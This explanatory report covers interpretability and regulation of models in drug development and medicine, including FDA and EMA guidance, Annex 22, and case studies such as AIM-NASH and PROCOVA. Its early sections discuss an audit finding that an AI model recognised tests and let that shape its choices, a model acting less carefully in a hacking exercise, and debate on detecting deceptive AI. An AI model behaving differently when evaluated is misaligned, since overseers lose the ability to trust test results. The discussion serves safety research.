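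$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

is high when the concept is present in the activations h. This is the same kind of weighted sum as a logistic regression on patient records, but with activations as its inputs.

A probe can learn a shortcut, like any other model. If most of its examples of tests involved hacking, it may be detecting hacking rather than tests. Even a good probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model used it. Researchers can check whether the model used it by strengthening or weakening the pattern in the activations and seeing whether the output changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did by swapping markers on X-rays.

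Anthropic inspected Mythos 5.2's activations in its pre-release audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the model's behaviour in automated tests. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 on whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. Scores of 2 to 5 meant that the evidence was weak or unconnected to anything the model did, and scores of 6 or more meant that it was linked to a concrete choice. The score was at least 6 in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

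The audit addresses a harder question than the test behind AISI's 96% figure, because a model can consider that it is being tested without acting on the thought. The two percentages come from different tests, so subtracting one from the other would not show how often Mythos 5.2 ignored its suspicion.

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how test recognition changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This is a serious gap for anyone deciding whether to deploy the model. In those 43% of transcripts, the model may have been more careful than it would be in use, or less careful, as Mythos 5 was in the hacking exercise. Running the same scenarios with the internal signs of test recognition weakened could give an estimate. Without one, the 43% is a reason to trust good results less, but not by any particular amount.

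### How much to expect from interpretability

In his 2025 essay "The Urgency of Interpretability", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes that researchers will develop something like an MRI scan for AI. He wants interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, before much more powerful systems are in wide use. One reason he gives is that a model that had learned to deceive people might behave well whenever they tested it, so looking inside would provide a separate check. He also points out that opacity keeps AI out of some high-stakes work, such as mortgage decisions that the law requires lenders to be able to explain.

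Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published an essay the same year called "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI". He argues that current methods recover only part of what a model computes, with errors, so researchers who find no sign of deception can't tell whether there is none or they missed it. Nanda doesn't think tests of behaviour are reliable enough either. He recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of defence, so that a deceptive model would have to get past all of them.

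The layers help less the more their failures overlap. If behavioural tests and internal inspection each miss 20% of deceptive models, and their failures are independent, together they miss 4%. If they miss exactly the same models, adding the inspection catches no more of them. Nobody has a large collection of deceptive models on which to measure the overlap.

Amodei and Nanda both want more interpretability research, and neither thinks good behaviour in tests is enough to show that a powerful model is safe. They differ mainly on how reliable internal inspection can become in time. The Mythos 5.2 audit gives each of them some support, because it linked the model's suspicion that it was being tested to its choices but did not measure the effect on its behaviour. A hospital could reasonably reject a model because of a bad internal finding, but even after a clean inspection it would still need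 to check the model's work on its own patients.

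## How drug regulators build the choice into risk assessment

A hospital can largely decide how much evidence it wants before relying on a model, but a drug company that uses a model in a trial or a factory also has to satisfy a regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) both ask for more evidence when a model's errors could do more harm, but they differ on whether a lack of interpretability should count against a model.

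### The FDA's seven steps

The main American text is the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, a draft released for comment in January 2025. It covers models that produce information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery and software that only saves a company work, such as a program for drafting documents. The recommendations are not binding, and the FDA doesn't endorse any particular kind of model.

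The company, or sponsor, works through seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help answer.
2. Define the context of use, which is the model's exact role and scope in answering that question, and name any other evidence that will count.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility, meaning trust in its performance for this use, based on evidence.
5. Carry out the plan.
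6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The model risk found in step 3 determines how demanding the later steps are. It combines two factors that the sponsor rates separately. Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to other evidence, and decision consequence is the seriousness of the outcome if the decision is wrong. Decision consequence depends only on the question, so giving the model a smaller part in a dangerous decision lowers model influence but not decision consequence.

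The FDA illustrates the first three steps with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, although some turned out to be at low risk. For a new trial, the sponsor wants a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and lab results, so that those at low risk can go home. Drug B is injectable and comes in multidose vials. A model would use images to check the fill level of every vial, and staff would measure the volume in a sample from each batch.

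| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which participants can go without inpatient monitoring? | Do the vials meet the fill volume specifications? |
| Other evidence | None | Measured samples from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

An error with Drug A could leave someone at home without proper treatment during a life-threatening reaction. A wrongly filled vial of Drug B could lead to a medication error, so the consequence is also high, but the measured samples reduce the model's influence.

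The low rating for Drug B makes more sense for common faults than for rare ones. Suppose staff measure 50 vials per batch. If a machine underfills 5% of the vials and the model misses them all, the sample has a 92% chance of including at least one. If the machine underfills one vial in 1,000, the chance is only about 5%. For rare faults, the model is almost the only check, so its influence is higher than the FDA's rating suggests.

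### Where opacity comes in

The FDA's risk matrix does not include interpretability. If the sponsor of Drug A replaced a neural network with a one-page points table, the model risk would still be high, because the table's output alone would still determine who goes home. The FDA drew the main concepts from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices. Engineers build such models from known equations, which may be why the matrix does not account for opacity.

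Opacity matters mainly in step 4. The FDA acknowledges that how a model reaches its conclusions can be difficult to understand, and says this may call for "methodological transparency", meaning a detailed account of how the sponsor developed the model rather than how the model arrives at an output. The plan should describe the model's inputs, architecture, features and parameters, and explain why the sponsor chose the modelling approach. It should also explain how the sponsor kept test data separate from development data, give a confidence interval for every performance estimate, and say how the sponsor estimated the uncertainty of the predictions. If a person will act on the output, the tests should measure how the person and the model perform together. The FDA may request minimal information about a low-risk model, but all of this and more about a high-risk one.

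A reviewer can learn more from these documents if the model is readable. With the parameters of a points table, she can recompute any participant's score and may notice a strange weight. A boosted-tree model could have thousands of parameters that tell her very little, so she has to rely more on the test results. But the seven steps don't require the sponsor to explain individual outputs or to show that a readable model would have performed worse. The rationale for the modelling approach comes closest, and a sponsor could write there that the black box was the most accurate model it tried.

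The draft lists five options for cases where the sponsor or the FDA decides in step 7 that the evidence is too weak for the level of risk. The applications to Drug A here are invented.

| Option | What it could mean for Drug A |
|---|---|
| Reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence | Give every low-risk participant a blood test six hours after the dose, before anyone goes home |
| Assess the model more rigorously, or add development data | Test it on participants from another trial |
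| Add controls that reduce the risk | Send participants home with a wearable monitor and a nurse on call |
| Change the modelling approach | Replace the black box with a points table, or the reverse |
| Reject or revise the context of use | Keep everyone in hospital, or use the model only for adults under 65 |

Adding evidence can greatly reduce the number of missed reactions. If the model misses 4% of reactions and the blood test catches 80% of those, fewer than 1% of people who have the reaction go home undetected. The blood test works equally well whether or not anyone can interpret the model, so a sponsor can compensate for an opaque model without explaining how it works.

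### The EMA's preference for transparent models

The EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) also makes stricter demands of higher-risk uses. It distinguishes "high patient risk", where a model affects patient safety, from "high regulatory impact", where it substantially affects a regulator's decision. Unlike the FDA, the EMA states a preference for transparent models, which it equates with interpretable ones. Its reasons are procedural fairness, accountability and the prevention of bias.

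The EMA acknowledges that several of the best-performing types of model are opaque, and says a black box may be acceptable if developers show that transparent models have "unsatisfactory performance or robustness". Developers should also supply a general rationale, details of the architecture and tuning, the test results, and a plan for monitoring the model and managing the problems its opacity causes. The EMA recommends that they discuss such a model with it in detail. Whenever possible, they should use SHAP or LIME to explain both the model as a whole and its individual outputs in use. For image models, the agency recommends saliency maps.

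This puts the burden of proof on developers who want to use a black box, as Rudin would, but the EMA doesn't define "unsatisfactory". A readable model can be less accurate than a black box and still be satisfactory, so the paper, read literally, doesn't let a developer justify a black box merely by showing that it is more accurate. Reviewers may be less strict, since the preference for readable models is not a ban on black boxes.

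The EMA also asks for prospective testing of high-risk models, particularly opaque models in late-stage trials. This means testing a model on data collected after the developers built it. The EMA is worried about leakage, where information from the test data reaches the developers. For example, the same patients may appear in two databases, or developers may already know how a trial turned out. If a model fails its test and the developers revise it, they need a completely new test set. In a pivotal trial, one of the late trials on which a drug's approval mainly rests, the sponsor must also freeze the model before anyone unblinds the data, and the model can't keep learning during the trial.

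Singling out opaque models makes sense because some leaks are visible in a readable model. A doctor would probably notice if a points table for detecting past heart attacks gave most of its points to a diagnosis of heart disease, one of the two suspect items in the heart attack survey. With a black box, she would need further analysis to see this.

### Drug A with a readable and an unreadable model

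The FDA's examples stop at step 3, so the numbers from here on are invented. Suppose the sponsor of Drug A tests two models on 2,000 participants from an earlier trial, 100 of whom had the reaction. The sponsor and the regulator have agreed that a model must be shown, with 95% confidence, to miss no more than 10% of reactions.

| | Readable model | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Participants it would send home | 1,000 | 1,300 |
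| Reactions among them | 4 | 3 |
| Upper bound on the share of reactions missed | 8.9% | 7.6% |

Both models pass. The difference between three and four missed reactions could easily be due to chance, so the black box's main advantage is that 300 more people avoid a night in hospital. That could be reason enough to choose it under the FDA's draft. The sponsor would have trouble justifying it under the EMA's paper, however, because the readable model is satisfactory by the agreed standard.

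Now suppose the readable model misses eight reactions. Its upper bound rises to 14%, and it fails. The sponsor can then show the EMA that a transparent model was unsatisfactory, at least if it made a serious attempt to build a good one. The failure hardly changes how the FDA would assess the black box, although it gives the sponsor a better rationale for choosing it.

| | FDA | EMA |
|---|---|---|
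| Risk rating | High for both models | High patient risk for both models |
| If both models pass | The sponsor can choose either | The readable model is preferable |
| If only the black box passes | The sponsor can choose the black box | The black box may be acceptable, with a plan for managing its opacity |
| Explanations of individual outputs | Not required | SHAP or LIME whenever possible, if the model is a black box |
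| Prospective test | Not specifically required | Expected for both, with most emphasis on black boxes in late-stage trials |

The choice of performance measure could matter more than either agency's view of opacity. A model that sent everyone home would be right about 95% of these participants and catch no reactions. To avoid such misleading scores, the EMA suggests measures that are insensitive to how rare an outcome is, and gives the Matthews correlation coefficient as an example:

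$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

TP is the number of reactions the model catches and FN the number it misses. TN is the number of people it correctly sends home, and FP the number it keeps in hospital unnecessarily. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. In the first comparison, the readable model scores 0.21 and the black box 0.30. A third model that sent home 1,800 people and missed 20 reactions would score higher, at 0.54, because it would keep so few people in hospital unnecessarily, but it would be the wrong choice for a life-threatening reaction. The EMA also recommends setting in advance performance thresholds that relate to the context of use, and the 10% limit on missed reactions would exclude the third model.

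The prospective test would be expensive because the sponsor would need about 2,000 new participants to observe 100 reactions. A trial of 300 would have about 15 reactions, and even a model that caught all 15 could have a miss rate of up to 18%, so the sponsor would not have shown that the model meets the 10% limit.

All of the test data come from people who stayed in hospital, and adding participants would not solve this problem. Suppose nurses in the earlier trials closely watched participants with abnormal liver results and gave them medicine at the first sign of a reaction. Few of these participants would then have a recorded reaction, and a model could learn that abnormal liver results lower the risk, just as the pneumonia model learned that asthma did. Running the model silently in the new trial would not reveal the error, because everyone would still be in hospital. A doctor reading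 a points table might ask why a bad liver result counts in a participant's favour. For Drug A, this is a better reason to prefer a readable model than the EMA's appeal to fairness and accountability. The FDA asks sponsors to describe how the test data apply to the context of use, but that helps only if somebody thinks of this problem.

### What SHAP and LIME can contribute

The EMA recommends these methods so that people can review and monitor black-box models. Monitoring is easier to justify than review. Suppose a laboratory changes its equipment during the Drug A trial, and a blood test's average SHAP contribution doubles within a week. Staff would know to investigate, even if no one has had a reaction yet. The SHAP values don't have to be very accurate for this, as long as the method stays the same. But staff could also detect the change by tracking the blood test results directly.

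Regulatory review requires more faithful explanations than these methods have produced. In Selbæk and Hammer's tests, the explanations mostly left out interactions, which could be important for Drug A. Two conditions might be dangerous only in combination, and a reviewer who relied on the explanations might miss the danger.

Explanations of individual outputs are riskier still. A trial doctor may see that a participant's kidney result lowered her predicted risk, and conclude that a worse result would have raised it. The impossibility theorems for feature attribution show that SHAP can't guarantee that this conclusion is correct. SHAP and LIME sometimes give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and the EMA doesn't say what to do then. The randomized experiment with hospital clinicians found no clear evidence that explanations helped them avoid being misled by a biased model. It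 would therefore be unwise to rely on a SHAP chart to stop a trial doctor from sending the wrong participant home.

The EMA recommends using saliency maps to "verify" that a model takes its features from relevant parts of an image. "Verify" is too strong, because a model can be biased even when its maps look reassuring, as Bassi and Attux's COVID-19 detector was.

A regulator could get more reliable information by asking the sponsor to change the inputs and rerun the model. For Drug A, the sponsor could slightly worsen the lab results, one at a time and then in pairs, and report how many participants moved between the low-risk and high-risk groups. If a worse liver result moved people into the low-risk group, doctors would know what to investigate. The EMA's section on explainability doesn't mention this kind of test.

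### A stricter draft for factories

If Drug B's manufacturer supplied the European Union, it would also have to follow the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) opened a consultation on a new annex to those rules, *Annex 22*. The draft covers models used in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

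Under the draft, a model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how well that process performs. Suppose inspectors catch 92% of underfilled vials. If the model catches 97 of 100 in a test, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate is 92.4%, just above the inspectors' rate. If it catches 95, the bound is about 90%. The model is probably still better than the inspectors, but 100 vials are too few to show it. The draft calls for "adequate statistical confidence", both overall and for subgroups, but doesn't set a level.

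During testing, the system should record which features contributed to each decision, using SHAP, LIME or heat maps where applicable. Somebody must then review these features before the manufacturer approves the test results. A readable model could meet this requirement easily, but the draft does not state a preference for one. It requires good performance and evidence about features from every model, whereas the EMA's reflection paper treats poor performance by readable models as the justification for using a black box.

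Explanations are more useful in this review than they are to someone deciding a single case. Before the model goes into use, reviewers can look at heat maps for hundreds of vials. If many of the maps highlight the label instead of the surface of the liquid, engineers can photograph vials with the label moved and see whether the model's answers change. Sensible-looking maps don't rule out a shortcut, so the draft's requirement for test data that cover all common and rare variations remains important.

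The drafters also ask manufacturers to consider an "undecided" output for cases where the model's confidence is very low. A worker could then measure the vial.

The draft excludes generative AI and large language models from critical uses, along with models that keep learning in use and models that may give different outputs for identical inputs. It accepts an opaque image network that always gives the same answer for the same photograph. The draft therefore excludes models because they change or give unrepeatable outputs, rather than because they are hard to interpret. However, it rules out language models by name, even though developers can often make their answers repeatable by removing the random element from the choice of words.

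Manufacturers may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but they must then monitor that person's performance as they would in any other manual process. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a Pharmaceutical Online column by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, illustrates why approving outputs one by one may not be enough. A client's AI tool classified reports of manufacturing problems by severity. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked plausible. A periodic review then showed that the tool always rated problems from one site as medium or low risk, although some should have been high. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, and the tool rated problems lower when the reports lacked words such as "sterile".

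Comparing several months of results by site exposed this fault. Highlighting the most influential words in each report might have missed it, because the fault was in how the tool treated absent words. The client now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it hasn't been trained on.

### What the two agencies agree on

In January 2026 the FDA and the EMA jointly published ten principles, *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (EMA, 2026). Under Principle 7, developers should consider interpretability, explainability and predictive performance. The principle doesn't rank them, so the EMA can keep its preference for interpretable models and the FDA doesn't have to adopt it.

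Principle 8 could have more practical effect. It calls for tests of the complete system, including how people interact with the AI. A sponsor that gives trial doctors SHAP charts would have to find out whether the doctors make better decisions with them. The FDA's draft makes a similar recommendation for models with a person in the loop.

Under principle 10, users and patients should get clear information in plain language about a model's context of use, performance, limitations, underlying data, updates, and interpretability or explainability. A participant in the Drug A trial might read that a computer model will determine whether she stays in hospital, that it missed 3 of 100 reactions in testing, and that nobody can trace how it reaches a particular result. This would help her decide whether to take part, but it would not explain a later decision to send her home, and the principle doesn't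 clearly entitle her to that explanation.

### Where the texts stand in December 2026

| Text | Status | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | Apparently still a draft | No known date for a final version |
| EMA reflection paper | Final since September 2024 | More detailed guidance on clinical development, due in 2027 |
| Annex 22 | Consultation draft | Publication expected in early 2027 |
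| Joint principles | Published in January 2026 | A shared FDA–EMA glossary of about 50 terms, due in late 2026 |

The FDA's plans are the hardest to predict. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer have both left, although the acting commissioner says AI is still a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as its contact at the FDA's drug centre, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now leads the agency-wide work. RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* reports that the drug centre has added four topics to its list of guidance planned for 2026.

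Any final version may use the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The FDA (2026) announced that it would make this change in new documents from November 16 because of an executive order that applies across the federal government. The new term covers the same technology, and existing guidance stays in effect as written.

In Europe, the EMA is preparing a concept paper on AI in clinical development for public consultation. Participants at a June meeting stressed that the new guidance should align with existing frameworks, including the FDA's draft (EMA, 2026). If the EMA does this, it will have to decide whether to keep its preference for transparent models, because the FDA's draft contains no such preference.

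In February 2026 the EMA said that the draft of Annex 22 had drawn about 1,300 comments and that it expected a final text by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June 16 meeting give early 2027. The main open question is whether to keep the ban on generative AI. According to the EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, an announcement of a workshop on June 30 and July 1, the consultation suggested support for potentially allowing such models. The drafting group therefore asked experts whether guardrails could reliably contain a model's fabrications, what evidence would show this, and whether some critical decisions should remain off limits to these models regardless of safeguards.

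The EMA expected the workshop to produce a report, but does not appear to have published one by early December. The ban was still in the draft in November. If the EMA lifts the ban, the annex will need another way to test models whose answers vary, because a manufacturer can't tell how such a model handles a case by running it once.

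## Four uses of models in drug development

Regulators have ruled on several models used in drug development, and their decisions depend heavily on what else could catch a model's mistakes. Companies use models to predict whether an impurity damages DNA, to score liver biopsies, to forecast how each trial participant will do, and to find new drugs. Explaining a model's output is much more necessary in some of these uses than in others.

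### Impurities that might damage DNA

Making a drug leaves traces of impurities in it, such as unused ingredients and by-products. Some chemicals are mutagenic, meaning they damage DNA in ways that can lead to cancer. The standard laboratory check is the Ames test, which exposes bacteria to a chemical and counts the mutants. Testing every possible impurity would be slow, because the manufacturer would first have to make or isolate enough of each one.

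The ICH M7 guideline lets manufacturers start with software when an impurity has no test results. (ICH, the International Council for Harmonisation, is where drug regulators and companies agree on common technical rules.) The manufacturer runs two kinds of model that predict the Ames result from the impurity's chemical structure. Instem's *Mutagenicity Assessment Under ICH M7* explains that an expert rule-based system looks for fragments associated with known ways of reacting with DNA, while a statistical model learns from similar compounds with known results. If neither raises a concern, the manufacturer can treat the impurity as non-mutagenic without a laboratory test. Otherwise it generally has to run the Ames test or keep the impurity below a limit, usually 1.5 micrograms a day for a drug that people take for life.

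The two methods are only partly independent, though Instem, a company in this field, calls them independent. Experts base many of their rules on the same published tests used to train the statistical models, so both methods could easily miss a mutagen of a kind that nobody has tested.

Both models should follow five principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has adopted for predicting a chemical's effects from its structure:

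1. A defined endpoint, such as the result of an Ames test.
2. An unambiguous algorithm.
3. A defined applicability domain.
4. Appropriate measures of how well the model fits its data, how stable it is and how well it predicts new compounds.
5. A mechanistic interpretation, "if possible".

A black-box model can therefore be acceptable even if its mechanism is unknown, but it must have a defined applicability domain. If an impurity is outside that domain, the lack of a warning does not count as a negative prediction. ICH's *M7(R2) Q&As* (2022) cites a 2019 paper by Amberg and colleagues on how to handle such cases.

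When the two models disagree, an expert can review their predictions and overrule either model. In an invented example, the rule-based system doesn't flag an impurity, but the statistical model gives it a 70% chance of being mutagenic. The software shows that the impurity shares a ring structure with 20 compounds in the training data, 14 of which were mutagenic. A chemist finds that all 14 also have a nitro group attached to an aromatic ring, a well-known cause of mutations. The impurity has no nitro group, and neither do the six compounds that tested negative. The statistical model is probably using the ring as a shortcut, like the hospital's marker on an X-ray.

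Six negative tests are weak evidence on their own, because up to 39% of such compounds could still be mutagenic. The chemist also needs to argue that nothing else in the molecule is likely to react with DNA. If she can, she has good grounds to overrule the statistical model. If the software had given her only the 70%, she would have had nothing to examine, and the manufacturer would have had to run the test or apply the strict limit.

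The opposite disagreement, in which the rule-based system finds a fragment that can damage DNA by a known mechanism but the statistical model predicts a negative result, is harder to dismiss. The negative prediction should count for little unless the model's training data include compounds with that fragment in similar surroundings. An Ames test would usually be the sensible choice.

Expert review seems to help. *Use of in silico systems and expert knowledge for structure-based assessment*, which informed the drafting of ICH M7, reports two surveys of US and European drug companies. Most relied mainly on a rule-based system, and at every company at least 78% of the negative predictions were correct. Additional expert input often raised that share above 90%. These percentages depend on how common mutagens are among the compounds tested. If a model correctly identifies 75% of mutagens and 85%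 of non-mutagens, 84% of its negative predictions are correct when 40% of the compounds are mutagenic, and 97% are correct when 10% are mutagenic.

If both models and the expert miss a mutagen, there may be no further check. The manufacturer would apply the ordinary limits on impurities, which can allow about 1 milligram a day, more than 600 times the strict limit. Any resulting cancers would appear years later, and doctors would be unlikely to trace them to the drug.

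### Reading liver biopsies

MASH, formerly called NASH, is a severe form of fatty liver disease. Trials of MASH drugs often use biopsies to decide who can take part and whether the drug worked. Pathologists grade each biopsy for fat (0–3), inflammation (0–3), ballooning (swelling of liver cells, 0–2) and fibrosis (scarring, 0–4). They often disagree. In one comparison, pairs of pathologists gave the same inflammation grade 45% of the time.

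EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes how AIM-NASH, a tool made by the US company PathAI, grades scanned slides in two stages. One set of neural networks labels each pixel as fat, scar tissue and so on. A second set converts the map of labels into grades. PathAI trained the second set on grades from ten pathologists and estimated each pathologist's tendency to grade high or low, so that the final tool could leave out that bias.

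The pathologist can display the pixel labels as a coloured overlay on the slide. Unlike a SHAP chart or a saliency map, the overlay shows something the model uses, because the labels are the input to the second stage. But nobody can follow how the second stage turns those labels into a grade.

The EMA qualified AIM-NASH in February 2025, meaning it accepts the tool for a stated context of use. The agency says this was its first such opinion on an AI-based method. The FDA (2025) qualified AIM-NASH in December, the first time it had qualified an AI drug development tool. Both decisions cover clinical trials and require a pathologist to review the output. The EMA's decision applies only to the current, locked version of the tool and to slides from one scanner model.

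The main validation study used 1,501 biopsies from three drug trials. Two expert pathologists set the correct grades, with a third to break ties. Eight pathologists then graded biopsies by eye, and six did so with AIM-NASH. The researchers measured agreement with the experts by weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average disagreement observed}}{\text{average disagreement expected by chance}}$$

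A two-grade disagreement counts twice as much as a one-grade disagreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers had decided in advance that AIM-NASH would pass if they could rule out a kappa more than 0.1 below that of pathologists working by eye.

| Feature | By eye | With AIM-NASH | Difference (95% interval) | AIM-NASH alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
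| Fat | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) | 0.675 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) | 0.416 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) | 0.562 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) | 0.636 |

AIM-NASH passed on all four features and was clearly better on inflammation and ballooning, where pathologists disagree most. It is less well tested on mild disease, since fewer than 1% of the biopsies had no fibrosis. A secondary analysis measured how well readers separated the two lowest fibrosis stages from the rest. The interval for the difference extended to −0.129, so a loss of more than 0.1 is possible.

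The last column shows that the pathologists' review added almost nothing to accuracy. One reason is that a pathologist who differs from AIM-NASH by one grade must still accept its grade, and only a difference of two or more sends the slide to a second pathologist. One-grade disagreements occurred in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and two-grade disagreements in fewer than 2%. The rule is meant to reduce individual bias. But many MASH trials count an improvement of one fibrosis stage as a success, so a disagreement too small to trigger a second opinion can decide whether a participant counts as having improved.

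The FDA says pathologists are "fully responsible" for the final interpretation. In practice, they mainly catch bad slides, signs of other diseases and large errors. These checks are useful, but a sponsor should not assume that a pathologist will correct smaller errors.

PathAI also had three pathologists judge whether the overlays marked each feature correctly in 160 small sections of tissue. The target was a success rate with a 95% interval entirely above 85%. The overlay for ballooning missed this target because its success rate was 87% but the interval began at 83%. The EMA acknowledged that the study had formally failed, but accepted the overlays because they are an optional aid and the pathologist also reads the slide. Pathologists found the overlays useful in only about 35% to 44% of cases. The agency approved the tool because its grades were accurate.

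Trial design provides some protection against wrong grades. If AIM-NASH makes the same mistakes in the drug and placebo groups, they will usually make a real effect harder to detect rather than create a false one. PathAI checked this by regrading biopsies from earlier trials with AIM-NASH and no pathologist. In a mid-stage trial of the drug resmetirom, AIM-NASH's grades showed that 41% of treated participants and 19% of those on placebo had improved by at least two points on the combined score for fat, inflammation and ballooning. The grades from the trial's main pathologist had shown 56% and 26%. The difference between drug and placebo was statistically significant with both sets of grades. In a trial of another drug, pegbelfermin, only the AIM-NASH grades showed a significant effect.

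The EMA found changes in both directions across these trials and no sign of systematic bias. The remaining danger is that a drug could distort the model's readings by changing how tissue looks on the slide. If a drug made scar tissue absorb less dye, AIM-NASH might underestimate scarring in everyone who took it, and comparing them with the placebo group would not reveal the mistake. A pathologist might notice scars left unmarked on the overlay, which is a good reason to keep the overlay despite its modest ratings.

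### Predicting each participant's outcome

In a trial of an Alzheimer's drug, some participants would decline faster than others whatever treatment they received. This variation makes the drug's effect harder to measure. Prognostic covariate adjustment, which the company Unlearn markets as PROCOVA, uses a model trained on earlier patients to predict how each participant would do on placebo. The prediction then enters the analysis as a covariate, an extra variable that accounts for some of the variation:

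$$Y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T_i + \beta_2 M_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here Y is the participant's actual outcome, T is 1 for the drug and 0 for placebo, and M is the model's prediction. The last term, ε, is the variation left over. The treatment effect is β₁, and fitting the equation to the trial data estimates it as

$$\hat\beta_1 = (\bar Y_{\text{drug}} - \bar Y_{\text{placebo}}) - \hat\beta_2\,(\bar M_{\text{drug}} - \bar M_{\text{placebo}})$$

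The first bracket is the difference in average outcome between the two groups. The rest corrects for any difference in their predicted outcomes. Suppose the drug group declines by 6 points on average and the placebo group by 8, but the model had predicted 1 point more decline for the drug group. If β̂₂ is 0.8, the correction subtracts 0.8 × 1 points, which changes the estimated effect from −2 to −2.8 points.

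If the predictions are worthless, randomization still gives both groups the same average prediction, apart from chance, so the correction averages out to about zero over many trials. Worthless predictions are also unrelated to the outcomes, so β̂₂ will be close to zero, the correction in any one trial will be small, and the analysis will give nearly the same answer as one without the model. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) agrees that the method gives unbiased estimates in large trials, whichever model makes the predictions, and that any bias in smaller trials is typically negligible.

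This protection requires that the predictions use only information from before treatment and that the company fixes the model independently of the trial's data. If the model used blood tests from the third month, the drug could change the predictions, and the correction could remove part of the drug's effect. Choosing among several models after seeing the results would also let a company pick the most favorable estimate.

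Good predictions allow a smaller trial. If R is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by roughly 1 − R². The number of participants needed shrinks by the same factor:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2\,(1-R^2)}{\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta^2\,(1-d)}$$

The 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size. Unlearn illustrated the method with an Alzheimer's trial of 402 people. The standard deviation σ was 9.1 points on a cognitive scale, the target effect Δ was 3.1 points, the share π assigned to treatment was three-fifths, and the expected dropout rate d was 30%. On held-out patients, a random forest's predictions had a correlation of 0.36 with the outcomes, and a deep-learning model's had 0.43. Unlearn multiplied these by 0.9 in case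 the models did worse in the new trial. Putting the numbers into the formula gives these sizes:

| Predictions | Correlation assumed | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 403 |
| Random forest | 0.36 × 0.9 | 361 |
| Deep learning | 0.43 × 0.9 | 343 |
| Deep learning, with a more cautious discount | 0.43 × 0.5 | 384 |

The deep-learning model would therefore reduce the number of participants needed by about 60. If a company enrolled only 343 people and the predictions turned out to be worthless, the trial's power would fall from 80% to about 73%. This would make the trial more likely to miss an effective drug, but no more likely to produce a positive result for an ineffective one.

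Unlearn also simulated trials of 500 people using a model trained on a different population. The average squared error of the estimated effect was 7.65 without adjustment for the model's predictions and 6.79 with it, while perfect predictions would have reduced it to 0.82. Adjusting with the poorly matched model therefore achieved only a small part of the possible gain, but it did not make the estimates less accurate on average.

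The EMA qualified the method for trials with continuous outcomes, such as a score on a scale, with several conditions. Companies should show that the method works better than adjusting for a few ordinary variables, such as age and the starting score. They should estimate the correlation on data that the model was not trained on, and test how the trial would perform if the correlation were lower. The trial must also remain large enough to detect side effects and meet its other aims. The agency did not require an interpretable model, and it did not endorse any particular way of building the model.

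Some regulators still object to the lack of interpretability. EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, met statisticians from European regulators in May. According to the minutes (EFSPI, 2026), the regulators called covariates that combine many measurements "problematic as they are not interpretable". The industry side asked why this should matter if such covariates are used only to improve precision.

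Industry has the better argument here, because the equation protects the estimate whether or not anyone understands M. Regulators have two stronger concerns, which an interpretable score would not resolve. They worry that every company will invent its own covariate, and some doubt that covariates justify smaller trials at all, because safety and subgroup analyses also need enough participants.

### Finding a new drug

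In September 2026, Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI to choose the protein TNIK as the drug's target and then to generate molecules that might block it. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

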